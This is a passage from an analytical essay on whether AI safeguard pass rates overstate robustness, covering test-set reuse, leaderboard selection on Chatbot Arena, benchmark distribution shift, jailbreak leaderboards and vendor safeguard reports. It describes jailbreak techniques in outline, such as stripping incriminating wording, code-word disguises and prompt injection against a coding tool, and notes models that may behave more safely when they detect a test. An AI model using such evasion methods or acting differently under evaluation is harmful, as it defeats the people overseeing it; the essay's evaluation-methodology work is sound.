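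For safeguards, the experiment is probably most relevant to adjusting a filter's threshold or choosing among a few training recipes. Such choices affect many prompts at once, so they can't easily fix one particular failure. Fregonara and colleagues also trained their models directly on the test cases to find out how far scores could rise, and accuracy reached 98.9% to 100% on every benchmark. Adding failed prompts to the training data falls between these two extremes, and the experiment didn't test it.

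### Similar models

One explanation for the mild results is that researchers keep testing nearly the same model. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong on an image. If two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made their mistakes independently, they would agree with probability

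μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

For these models that comes to 0.62 on average, but the real figure was 0.85. This agreement makes the models' scores strongly correlated, so a model is less likely to come out on top by luck.

Mania and colleagues calculated how much similarity between models helps. With 50,000 test images, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models, all chosen in advance, before the risk that any score is off by more than 1 point exceeds 5%. Accounting for similarity allows about four times as many. They also prove a result for models chosen based on earlier scores, but it assumes that every model the researcher might build resembles one of a limited number of reference models.

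Successive versions of a safeguard are surely similar too, but agreement between them is weak evidence of this when failures are rare. Two safeguards that each fail independently on 1% of prompts agree on 98% of them. A more serious problem is that teams can aim repairs at the test. The filter that blocks 31 failed prompts word for word is almost identical to the previous version, yet its entire 6-point improvement is overfitting. Similarity therefore probably protects teams that change general settings from overfitting much better than it protects teams that patch individual failures.

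### Tasks with many possible answers

ImageNet models choose among 1,000 labels, which also makes overfitting harder. The contestant who climbed a leaderboard by flipping coins could rely on a random answer to a yes-or-no question being right half the time. With 1,000 labels, a random answer is nearly always wrong, and learning that it was wrong leaves 999 possibilities. In *The Advantages of Multiple Classes for Reducing Overfitting from Test Set Reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) derived limits on how far reusing a test set can inflate a score, given the number of tests, test cases and labels. Their theory assumes that the person running the tests has no idea which label is correct. In their experiments, they also tried to reduce that uncertainty by starting from a good classifier.

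This explanation almost certainly doesn't carry over to safeguards. Each output is judged simply as harmful or not, and the team already knows that the right response to every attack prompt is to block it. A safeguard that refused everything would pass the whole test without any feedback. But a safeguard also has to answer legitimate requests, so a separate test of harmless prompts gives some of the protection against overfitting that uncertainty about labels gives in ImageNet. That test wouldn't catch a narrow filter that blocks only the known attacks and lets harmless prompts through.

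### Strategies that fit in a few words

In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful strategies in machine learning are usually short, using AI agents as researchers. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but often ends up with a short list of familiar choices, which can encode little about the quirks of a particular test set. The same reasoning is behind the limit on overfitting that comes from counting a project's possible histories.

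Agents are convenient for testing this because a new copy starts with no information about an earlier copy's work. In each experiment, an agent called the explorer spent up to several hundred rounds improving a model, and received only the model's score on a validation set. A second agent summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third, the reproducer, had to rebuild the model from this summary and the training data, without the validation data. The eight tasks included image classification, language modelling and predicting people's incomes from census data.

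The researchers did this at 41 points where an explorer had reached a new best score. In 38 of them, the reproducer's model matched the explorer's to within 5%. One strategy for training a language model could still be reproduced from a 16-token summary, but not from an eight-token one. Without a summary, reproducers only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the short summaries did carry useful information.

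In a separate experiment, the explorer was told only whether each new model had beaten the best so far, not its score. The models were as good as before on all eight tasks. With at most 50 tests and seven improvements, this feedback is limited enough to give useful guarantees. On the five classification tasks, the 95% margins were between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and validation and fresh data differed by at most 1.9 points. The guarantee for the 32-token summaries is much weaker. With 5,000 validation cases and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the researchers' formula rules out only errors larger than about 20 points. The successful reproductions are therefore mainly experimental evidence.

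Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the explanation fail. They gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 results, the validation score was then more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. None of the 38 could be reproduced from a 128-token summary, so this check flagged them all. It also wrongly flagged six of the other 64 results.

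Like the honest explorers, a safeguard team wants a safeguard that really works, but it has access to the test cases, as only the cheating explorers did. Whether its changes can be described briefly depends on how it uses those cases. "Train on fictional framings and lower the filter's threshold to 0.4" fits easily into 32 tokens, but a model trained on the full text of 31 failures may depend on details that no short summary could convey.

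A developer could test its own work this way by giving a second team a brief description of the safeguard, without the test prompts or anything derived from them, and checking whether the rebuilt version does as well on the old test. The 5% tolerance would have to be much tighter, since it would accept a pass rate of 94% as a match for 99%. None of these studies tried this with safeguards, and a failed reproduction could also mean that the description left out something important.

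### Reacting only to clear improvements

Blum and Hardt offered another explanation when they introduced the Ladder. If researchers respond only to convincing new records and ignore all other results, they act as if the leaderboard used the Ladder, even when it publishes every score. Most of the chance patterns in the test set then have no influence on what they build next.

The explorers that were told only about new records show that good research is possible with so little feedback. Safeguard developers usually use more. A version that does worse than the last one still produces failures worth reading, and it would be strange for a team to ignore a new jailbreak because the overall score hadn't improved. This explanation therefore applies to developers who look only at pass rates, not to those who examine every failure.

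It also assumes that there is only one record to break. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, examined what happens when a benchmark reports several scores and users can weigh them as they like. Suppose three versions of a safeguard have these failure rates:

| Version | Biology attacks | Cyber attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 4% | 4% | 4% |
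| C | 9% | 1% | 5% |

If the team tests them in this order and sees a result only when it sets a new record for the average, it doesn't see C's result. With separate scores, the team sees C's result too, because C is the best version for anyone who cares mainly about cyber attacks. With more criteria, more versions can be the best on at least one of them, so the team learns more about this particular test set.

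Allouah and Duchi proved that scoring models on several criteria can greatly increase the number of test cases a benchmark needs. Their result assumes the benchmark must accurately report the best score so far for every possible weighting of the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the necessary size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. But it grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches about √k, the size needed to answer arbitrary adaptive questions. It reaches that size when the number of criteria is proportional to log k. The growth is much slower if users only compare models on one criterion at a time.

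For a team that runs 40 tests, √k is about 6, so the theorem alone gives little reason to worry. It gives more reason to worry about an automated search that runs tens of thousands of tests, because √k is then over 100.

### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

To see whether the problem could occur on real benchmarks, Allouah and Duchi attacked four collections of archived language-model results. Their attacker combines two existing models, using a random rule to decide which of them answers each prompt. Because both models' results are already on file, scoring a combination takes almost no computation, and the attacker can submit thousands. It then builds a final combination by taking a vote of the most promising rules on every prompt, much as the contestant combined random lists of answers.

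The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the attacker gets feedback on a submission only if its overall score is a new record. With several scores, the attacker sees a submission's results for each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The table gives the 90th percentile, across 250 trials, of the gap between the best published score and the best score on held-out examples. A false winner is a final combination that ranked first on the reused examples but not on the held-out ones.

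| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused examples | Gap, one score | Gap, several scores | False winners, one score | False winners, several scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

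The gap averaged 4.1 points with one score and 8.4 with several, and the share of false winners rose from 48.5% to 95.2%. No final combination ranked first on the held-out examples. The amount of feedback explains much of the difference. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw results for about two of its random combinations with a single score and about 1,000 with several.

These attacks were designed solely to exploit the test, and took 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Still, their result makes the evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet, which ranked entries by a single score, less reassuring for safeguard developers. Safeguard evaluations commonly report separate rates for different types of harm and for refusals of harmless requests. A team that also sees which individual prompts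 failed gets much more detailed feedback than this attacker did, although it runs far fewer tests and is trying to build a safeguard that works.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Commercial pressure can change how people use a benchmark. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These votes determine each model's Arena Score, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased models there and could choose to publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. LMArena, which runs the platform, reported a total of more than 300 pre-release tests in *Celebrating Community Impact*.

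To estimate how much this helps, Singh and colleagues simulated model variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the best score as the number of variants grew. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

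LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the estimate. It calculates that the best of 50 tested variants would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says the larger estimate comes from drawing scores from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues, however, say they generated sample votes and computed scores from them.

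Much of the disagreement comes from what each side assumed about the variants. LMArena simulated identical ones, so the 11 points are entirely due to luck. A rough check gives a similar figure of about 14 points. After 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 scores should be about 2.25 standard errors too high. The 17-point difference between the two identical copies is also unremarkable, because their published error margins of about 20 points imply an average difference of 12 between identical models.

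Singh and colleagues simulated variants whose scores differ much more. For the best of 20 to gain 50 points, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck would account for only a small part of that spread, and the winner really would be better by nearly the full 50 points as judged by Arena voters. The gain would then come mostly from having more models to choose from. This may be unfair to a company that can submit only one, but the winner's score would still be roughly accurate.

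LMArena is right that new votes reduce the part of a score's inflation due to luck. If the old votes stay in the average, a bonus of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 after another 3,000 and to about 1 after another 27,000. LMArena also promised that when a company has tested more than 10 models in parallel, it will label the released model's score provisional until the model has collected 2,000 new votes. But new votes from the same kind of visitor can't correct for a model that has learned to please those visitors in particular. Singh and colleagues found that adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard doesn't represent the Arena itself, because it is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge.

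A fixed set of attack prompts doesn't keep collecting data the way a vote-based leaderboard does, so a pass rate inflated by luck stays inflated until someone writes more prompts. If a developer selects a configuration on 520 prompts, then pools those results with results from 520 new ones, half of the original inflation remains.

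## When test attacks are not a sample of real attacks

Testing a safeguard on 520 new prompts shows how much luck and reuse inflated its earlier score. But the same people usually write the new prompts, with the same ideas about what an attack looks like. The theory of adaptive data analysis has the same limit, because it compares a score with the score on fresh cases drawn in the same way. People who attack a released model don't draw from the developer's collection, so the failure rate in use can differ from the failure rate on fresh test prompts even if reuse hasn't inflated the score.

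### Why a clean result sets no limit on its own

A construction by Kaur shows how large this second gap can be. Let Q be the distribution that test prompts come from and P the distribution of attempts in use. Let h(x) be 1 if the safeguard fails on attempt x and 0 if it doesn't. A test with no failures gives an upper bound on the average of h over Q. Suppose the safeguard fails on every attempt of some type A and on no others. Its failure rate is then Q(A) in testing and P(A) in use, and Q(A) can be close to zero while P(A) is close to one.

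For example, type A might make up one in 10,000 test prompts but 99% of attempts after release. The safeguard would then have a 95% chance of getting through 520 test prompts without a failure, but it would fail on 99% of attempts after release. A much larger test would eventually reveal the problem, unless nobody writes type A prompts for it.

Real safeguards are unlikely to be this bad. The point is that a claim about use needs an assumption connecting P to Q, which the test results can't supply. One simple assumption is that no kind of attempt is more than c times as common in use as in the test. Then

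E_P[h] ≤ c · E_Q[h]

If c is 10, the 0.57% bound from a test with no failures on 520 prompts becomes 5.7% in use. If c is 175, the bound exceeds 100% and rules out no failure rate. If attackers use a method missing from the test, no finite value of c is large enough.

### How far two benchmarks are from ordinary traffic

Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had a similarity to one another of 0.18 when measured by their words and 0.19 when a neural network compared their meaning, but their similarity to the user queries was only 0.057 and 0.055, respectively. On two other measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so a developer can't treat the two benchmarks as samples from one population.

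This doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, because most people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were using a chatbot normally, and a good collection of attacks should look different from normal use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks. Also, a safeguard might do equally well on two very different sets of prompts, so a distance between the sets doesn't imply a difference in failure rates.

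Other evidence also points to a poor match with real attacks. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that both benchmarks rely heavily on openly incriminating wording. When that wording was removed, average attack success across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. An AI judge scored the answers, so the exact figures depend partly on its judgement. But if real attackers avoid such wording, a safeguard can do very well on these tests by reacting to words that real attacks seldom contain. The paper also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to others in the set, which makes its effective sample size much smaller.

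### How tuning widens the gap

Tuning can make an unrepresentative test more misleading. Divide attacks into families that work in similar ways. Let q_k be the share of family k in the test, p_k its share in use, and f_k the safeguard's failure rate on it. The failure rate in use minus the failure rate in testing is then

gap = Σ p_k·f_k − Σ q_k·f_k = Σ (p_k − q_k)·f_k

Because both sets of shares add up to 1, the gap is zero when the safeguard fails equally often on every family, however badly the test represents real attacks. Tuning makes the failure rates unequal because a team fixes the failures it sees, which lowers f_k most for the families that are common in the test. If those families are less common among real attacks, the gap grows.

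Suppose the test covers only one family of attacks, which accounts for half of the attacks in use, and the safeguard fails on 6% of attacks both inside and outside that family. The team trains the safeguard until it fails on 0.5% of the tested family. Some of the benefit carries over to the other attacks, and the failure rate on those drops to 5%. The failure rate in use is now 2.75%, less than half of what it was, so the training was worthwhile. But the test, which was accurate before the training, now understates the failure rate in use by a factor of 5.5.

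The 2.25-point gap in this example isn't due to sampling error. It would remain even if the test contained a million prompts and the team wrote new ones from the same family for every run. A holdout doesn't help either if its prompts come from that family.

A safeguard can also learn something narrower than a family of attacks, such as the wording of particular prompts. A developer can check for that by rewording the test prompts. Finding a missing family is harder, because someone has to think of a kind of attack that the test doesn't include.

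### One published prompt and 200 rewordings

*Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View* (Libert and Henselmans, 2026) summarizes an experiment on wording by the Aithos Foundation, which gives the full account in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*. Aithos started from a scenario published in 2023 that tempts an AI assistant to trade on inside information. It wrote 200 versions with the same meaning: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. It ran every version 100 times on each of eight language models.

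Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published wording, and about as often with versions of similar length, but almost never with much shorter or much longer ones. LLaMA 3.3 made it in more than 85% of runs with the published wording, but hardly ever with the much shorter versions.

So a model's response to one wording can be a poor guide to how it handles the same request reworded. But the famous prompt made these models look less safe than they were on many of the rewordings, whereas this section is about tests that make models look safer than they are. Aithos suggests that the prompt was in the models' training data and that this made the weakness worse. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't compare models trained with and without the prompt. Some models older than the prompt also did worst near the published wording.

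Selection might explain part of the result. Researchers tend to publish scenarios that make models misbehave, so the published wording may be unusually effective and most rewordings weaker. The dataset also carried a canary string, a marker that helps developers keep a text out of their training data. Aithos Foundation's *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* does not establish the cause.

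### Public prompts and new ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), the error goes in the more worrying direction. Young tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young concludes that it generalizes best.

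Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A filter that blocked nothing would have scored 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. A rough calculation from Young's totals shows that Qwen3Guard blocked about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones, so the harmless prompts don't explain its drop. Granite Guardian blocked about half of the harmful prompts in each set. But it also blocked about a third of the harmless prompts, so it barely separated harmful from harmless and its accuracy had little room to fall.

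Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones. The new prompts were also written differently, as plausible business or research requests, which are harder to distinguish from legitimate ones. Young acknowledges that the results can't separate these explanations.

### New threats in live traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what happens when new families of attack appear. It followed a filter that the security company Sangfor put into commercial service on 30 March 2026. Over the next three months, the researchers selected six threats that were getting past the filter: three new styles of jailbreak and three harmful topics that its training had not covered. They built a test set for each threat, mostly from live traffic, and retrained the filter for each threat in turn.

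The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful requests a filter catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. A perfect filter scores 100.

| Version of the filter | Six public benchmarks: average (range) | Six new threats: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 85.3 (77.0–93.7) | 58.3 (21.6–84.1) |
| After six updates | 86.8 (76.8–94.7) | 97.9 (96.2–99.2) |

The filter's average rose by 40 points on threats that customers were facing and by 1.5 points on the benchmarks. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have missed both the original weakness and the repair.

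Training the filter on one threat helped it somewhat against later ones. For the five threats after the first, earlier updates had raised the filter's score by 3 to 11 points before it trained on the threat itself. Training on that threat then added 11 to 74 points. Training helped much more against other attacks from the same family. The researchers tested the filter on versions of the three jailbreak styles that they reproduced from academic papers and did not use in training. Its scores on these rose from 71–82 to 92–97, so it had learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own examples.

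The researchers chose these six threats after the filter had handled them badly, so the 58.3 at release is not its average score on all new threats. A poor score can also come from blocking harmless requests rather than missing attacks. For one jailbreak style, the original filter caught 97% of harmful requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. Two of the researchers work at Sangfor, which sells the filter.

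### An average and an attacker who adapts

All these scores are averages over a fixed set. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't have to use the test's mix of attacks. Someone who finds the family on which the safeguard is weakest, and keeps using it, succeeds at the rate

max_k f_k

rather than at the average Σ q_k·f_k. Suppose a test covers nine families, each with a failure rate of 1%, and a tenth family that isn't in the test works 60% of the time. If the team cuts the nine rates to 0.1%, the reported failure rate improves tenfold, but an attacker who knows the tenth family still succeeds 60% of the time. How much protection the safeguard gives then depends on how hard that family is to find.

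The difference can be large even when a test includes the weakest family. For image classifiers built to resist tampering, *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a 23.5-point gap between average robustness across several kinds of tampering and robustness against the worst case.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original tests. Nasr and colleagues explain that the original tests mostly used fixed sets of known attacks, or general-purpose automated attacks with little computing power. A defence could have done well on such tests even if its developers had built only one version and tested it once, so the difference between the old and new results does not measure how much tuning and selection inflated the old ones.

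To separate these causes, researchers would have to test each defence on its original prompts, on new prompts from the same source, and against an adapting attacker. If a defence failed more often on the new prompts than on the original ones, that would point to selection or reuse. Any further rise in failures against the adapting attacker would come from the weakness of the original test. Comparing only the results from the original prompts and the adapting attacker would combine the two effects.

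### When a failed attack is good evidence

None of this makes strong tests useless. Kaur measures a test's strength by comparing how often it succeeds against unsafe and safe systems. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure gets a harmful output from an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it gets one from an acceptably safe system. If n independent attempts all fail, the odds that the system is unsafe change by the factor

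Λ₀ = [ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ]ⁿ

Kaur's illustrative values are 90% for q₁ and 10% for q₀. With these values, one failed campaign divides the odds by nine, the same ratio as in MacDermott's example. A developer would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get as much evidence from a fixed test that compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

A red team's high success rate against unsafe systems isn't enough to make a failed campaign strong evidence of safety. If the red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, a failed campaign divides the odds that a system is unsafe by only 1.5. If the two rates are equal, a failed campaign provides no evidence.

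A developer can estimate q₁ by running the same campaign against a system it knows is unsafe. Kaur says laboratories often build such systems but almost never report the result. The estimate may still be too high if the system under test behaves more safely when it detects a test.

Tuning can also reduce q₁. Suppose a developer repairs everything a red team finds and then invites the same team back with the same methods. The team might now succeed against only 20% of systems that remain unsafe in other ways. With q₀ still at 10%, another failed campaign would divide the odds by only 1.1. The developer should therefore use a comparison system that has gone through the same repairs, or bring in a team with different methods.

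### Four models and the same 1,500 attacks

A July 2026 comparison by the nonprofit FAR.AI shows how informative a shared test can be. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known jailbreak components into 1,000 random attacks and 500 attacks designed by an experienced red-teamer, then ran all 1,500 against four leading models. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

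An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one or more domains. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked at least half the time, they retested it on 24 others. They used the full set only for attacks that passed both rounds. The costs in the table are estimates of what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

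| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost, by domain (excluding biology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $102–$206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $307–$581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

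Grok and Gemini are the comparison systems that Kaur asks for, because they show that these attacks can break a leading model. If 1.8% of random attacks worked on Claude Fable 5, as they did on Gemini, the chance of 1,000 independent attacks all failing would be less than one in ten million. The tested attacks share components, so they are not independent and the evidence is weaker than that, but it is still strong evidence that Fable's safeguards resist this kind of attack much better than Gemini's.

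This result is weaker evidence that Fable is hard to break by other means. The $14,200 is a lower bound at 95% confidence, based on the rule of three. Finding no successful attack in 1,000 random combinations of components suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations work. But there are more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 could still work. An attacker choosing at random would probably have to test hundreds to find one, though one with a better method might need far fewer. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, mainly because of their cost, and say that these can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards.

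The automated grader also made the test stricter about what counted as a jailbreak. Staff checked 600 responses by hand and found that the grader had missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If it missed the same share everywhere, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The comparison between models probably still holds, since the same grader scored all four, but a count of zero doesn't rule out attacks that work on half of all requests.

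*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have patched the exact versions in circulation. Developers can now ask FAR.AI for the full report, including details of the jailbreaks that worked. That should help them repair their safeguards, but it would also make a clean result on the same attacks in a later edition weaker evidence than it was in July.

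## Does a tuned safeguard's pass rate overstate its robustness? The argument by premises

The worry about clean results on familiar attacks applies to tuned safeguards in general. One can write it as an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer tries many configurations on the same tests or closely related ones.
2. The results decide which configurations it keeps and how it changes them.
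3. The tests' random errors or blind spots are large compared with the real differences between configurations.
4. The published pass rate comes from those tests.
5. The published pass rate therefore overstates the safeguard's true robustness, by an amount that readers cannot compute.

The conclusion claims that the published score is too high and that readers can't compute the excess, and these claims need different support. The proof behind the optimizer's curse shows that if a developer chooses a safeguard by its score and publishes the winning score, that score is on average too high for fresh prompts of the same kind. The size of the excess depends on premise 3. The second claim holds only if developers don't publish the figures needed to compute the excess.

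The step from fresh test prompts to real use is less certain, because other errors can push the score down. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings and restrictions in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the evaluation moved its score substantially up or down. The study covers agents that run into obstacles, not safeguards under attack, but it shows that an artificial test can make a model look less safe than it is. Tuning could then inflate a score that started out too low, so the final score could be either too high or too low.

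### How many configurations developers try

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company considered its new protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons good enough for release. The main protection is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, language models that monitor the protected model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic describes its approach as iterative, but the main text does not give the number of versions it tried, which could be three or three hundred. The public report is a redacted version of a fuller internal one, and Anthropic may have an exact count on file.

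Anthropic could have tried many classifiers quickly, since it needed only 30 to 40 minutes to create a new one in response to a jailbreak and another one to two hours to evaluate it.

Later documents report several configurations. Anthropic says attackers disguised dangerous answers with code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. It responded by replacing its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both sides of the conversation. This cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half but needed 50% more computing power, so Anthropic built a cheaper two-stage system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares several such designs and recommends the one that proved most robust in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. The winning design's results come from the same comparison that selected it, which is the situation the optimizer's curse describes. But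 the paper also identifies the losing designs, which few product announcements do.

Similar tests also recur across model cards. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published a month later, both list evaluations with challenging prompts, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. An evaluation can keep its name while its prompts change, so these tests are closely related but not necessarily identical. xAI (2025) describes a more direct overlap in its August 2025 card for Grok 4. It measured jailbreak resistance by adding attacks to the same harmful queries it used to test ordinary refusals.

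It is therefore well documented that developers try several configurations on related tests, but the claim that they tried many is a guess for any particular product. The public rarely knows the number, though outside researchers found that Meta tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena.

### What developers do with the results

Developers confirm that test results guide what they build. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that the company uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready, which safeguards to ship with it and what to focus on in the next round of safety training. It also warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Similarly, according to the system card overview relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became less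 resistant to jailbreaks.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) documents one such change. SecureBio received access on 26 October. In one variant, OpenAI had switched off its biology classifiers, so the model's own refusals were the only protection. On a benchmark that asks an agent to get around the screening of DNA orders, this variant refused 2.1% of the requests. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this on 30 October and received updated variants on 6 November. With the classifiers still off, the new variant refused 100% of the requests. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

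Reusing the benchmark was valuable here because the drop stood out against the earlier scores of 100%. The 100% after the repair is harder to interpret. OpenAI may have restored whatever had made its earlier models refuse, or it may have trained the new variant on requests very similar to SecureBio's, and a retest on the same benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

The classifiers blocked every request to the variants with all production safeguards, so the complete safeguard's pass rate on this benchmark was 100% both before and after the repair, even though one of its layers had almost stopped working. SecureBio considers that layer important because attackers might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

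### How large the errors are

The size of test errors relative to real improvements depends on the test. Anthropic reports that its 2025 release candidate blocked 99.7% of a set of 10,000 attacks. It made the set by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions, or about 400 attacks per question. If results for the same question had a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be about 41, and the 10,000 attacks would carry as much information as roughly 245 independent ones. The standard error would then be 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.05 if all the attacks were independent, and would exceed the 0.3% failure rate.

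In another Anthropic test, the release candidate blocked 98.3% of attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. The main text doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement could be luck. If 100 configurations all had a true failure rate of 5%, the best could have a measured rate of 1.6% on 200 attacks by luck alone, close to the candidate's 1.7%, but only 4.1% on 3,200 attacks. These figures assume independent errors, and a search through 100 substantially different classifiers seems unlikely, so most of the improvement on these attacks is probably real.

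The main text also leaves open whether the release candidate had been trained on these attacks or variations of them, which is a more serious question. However, the set was unusually hard because Anthropic kept only attacks that had extracted at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The 1.7% failure rate may therefore be higher than the rate on ordinary jailbreak attempts.

Rounding can hide errors of this size. In its model card for Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) reports the share of harmful queries that the model answered, rounded to two decimal places. A result of 0.00 could mean anywhere from 0 to 14 failures in 3,000 queries. When xAI added jailbreaks to the user's message, two versions of the model scored 0.01 and 0.02. The unrounded rates could be almost equal or differ by nearly 2 percentage points.

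The same card reports poor results on two benchmarks. Grok had a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm, which tests agents on harmful tasks, and an attack success rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection. If xAI had tuned Grok hard on these benchmarks, it would probably have reported better numbers, so selection is unlikely to have improved these results much.

Blind spots can cause much larger errors. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test of the automatic safety check in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a new attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to give the same result, the first test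 amounts to 72 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.1%, compared with 0.4% for 720 independent runs. Both bounds are far below 60%, but they apply only to scenarios like the 72 tested, so the difference between the two results is not evidence of tuning.

The third premise is therefore strong for rare failures and unfamiliar attacks, but weak where a developer reports a large improvement on a large and varied test.

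### Which safeguard the published figure describes

The fourth premise assumes that developers publish a score for the shipped configuration on the tests they used to develop it. The evidence in the 2025 report is more mixed than that:

| Evidence | System tested | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public challenge | Earlier classifiers | New ones, written by participants | Of 339 people who got past the first question, four answered all eight |
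| 25 biology questions | Release candidate | Known jailbreak techniques | 99.7% blocked |
| Earlier bug bounty | Release candidate | Attacks written against an early version | 98.3% blocked |
| Rapid-response trial | Classifier retrained for the trial | Later half of an older collection | Attack success cut from 11% to 0.53% |

The public challenge is the strongest evidence about how much effort it takes to break a safeguard. The four who succeeded needed an average of 50 hours, and none took less than an estimated 33. Because they wrote new attacks, patching on an old test set can't explain this result. But the safeguard they attacked differs from the classifiers in production, which Anthropic warns may be less robust because they are smaller and were meant to block fewer harmless requests.

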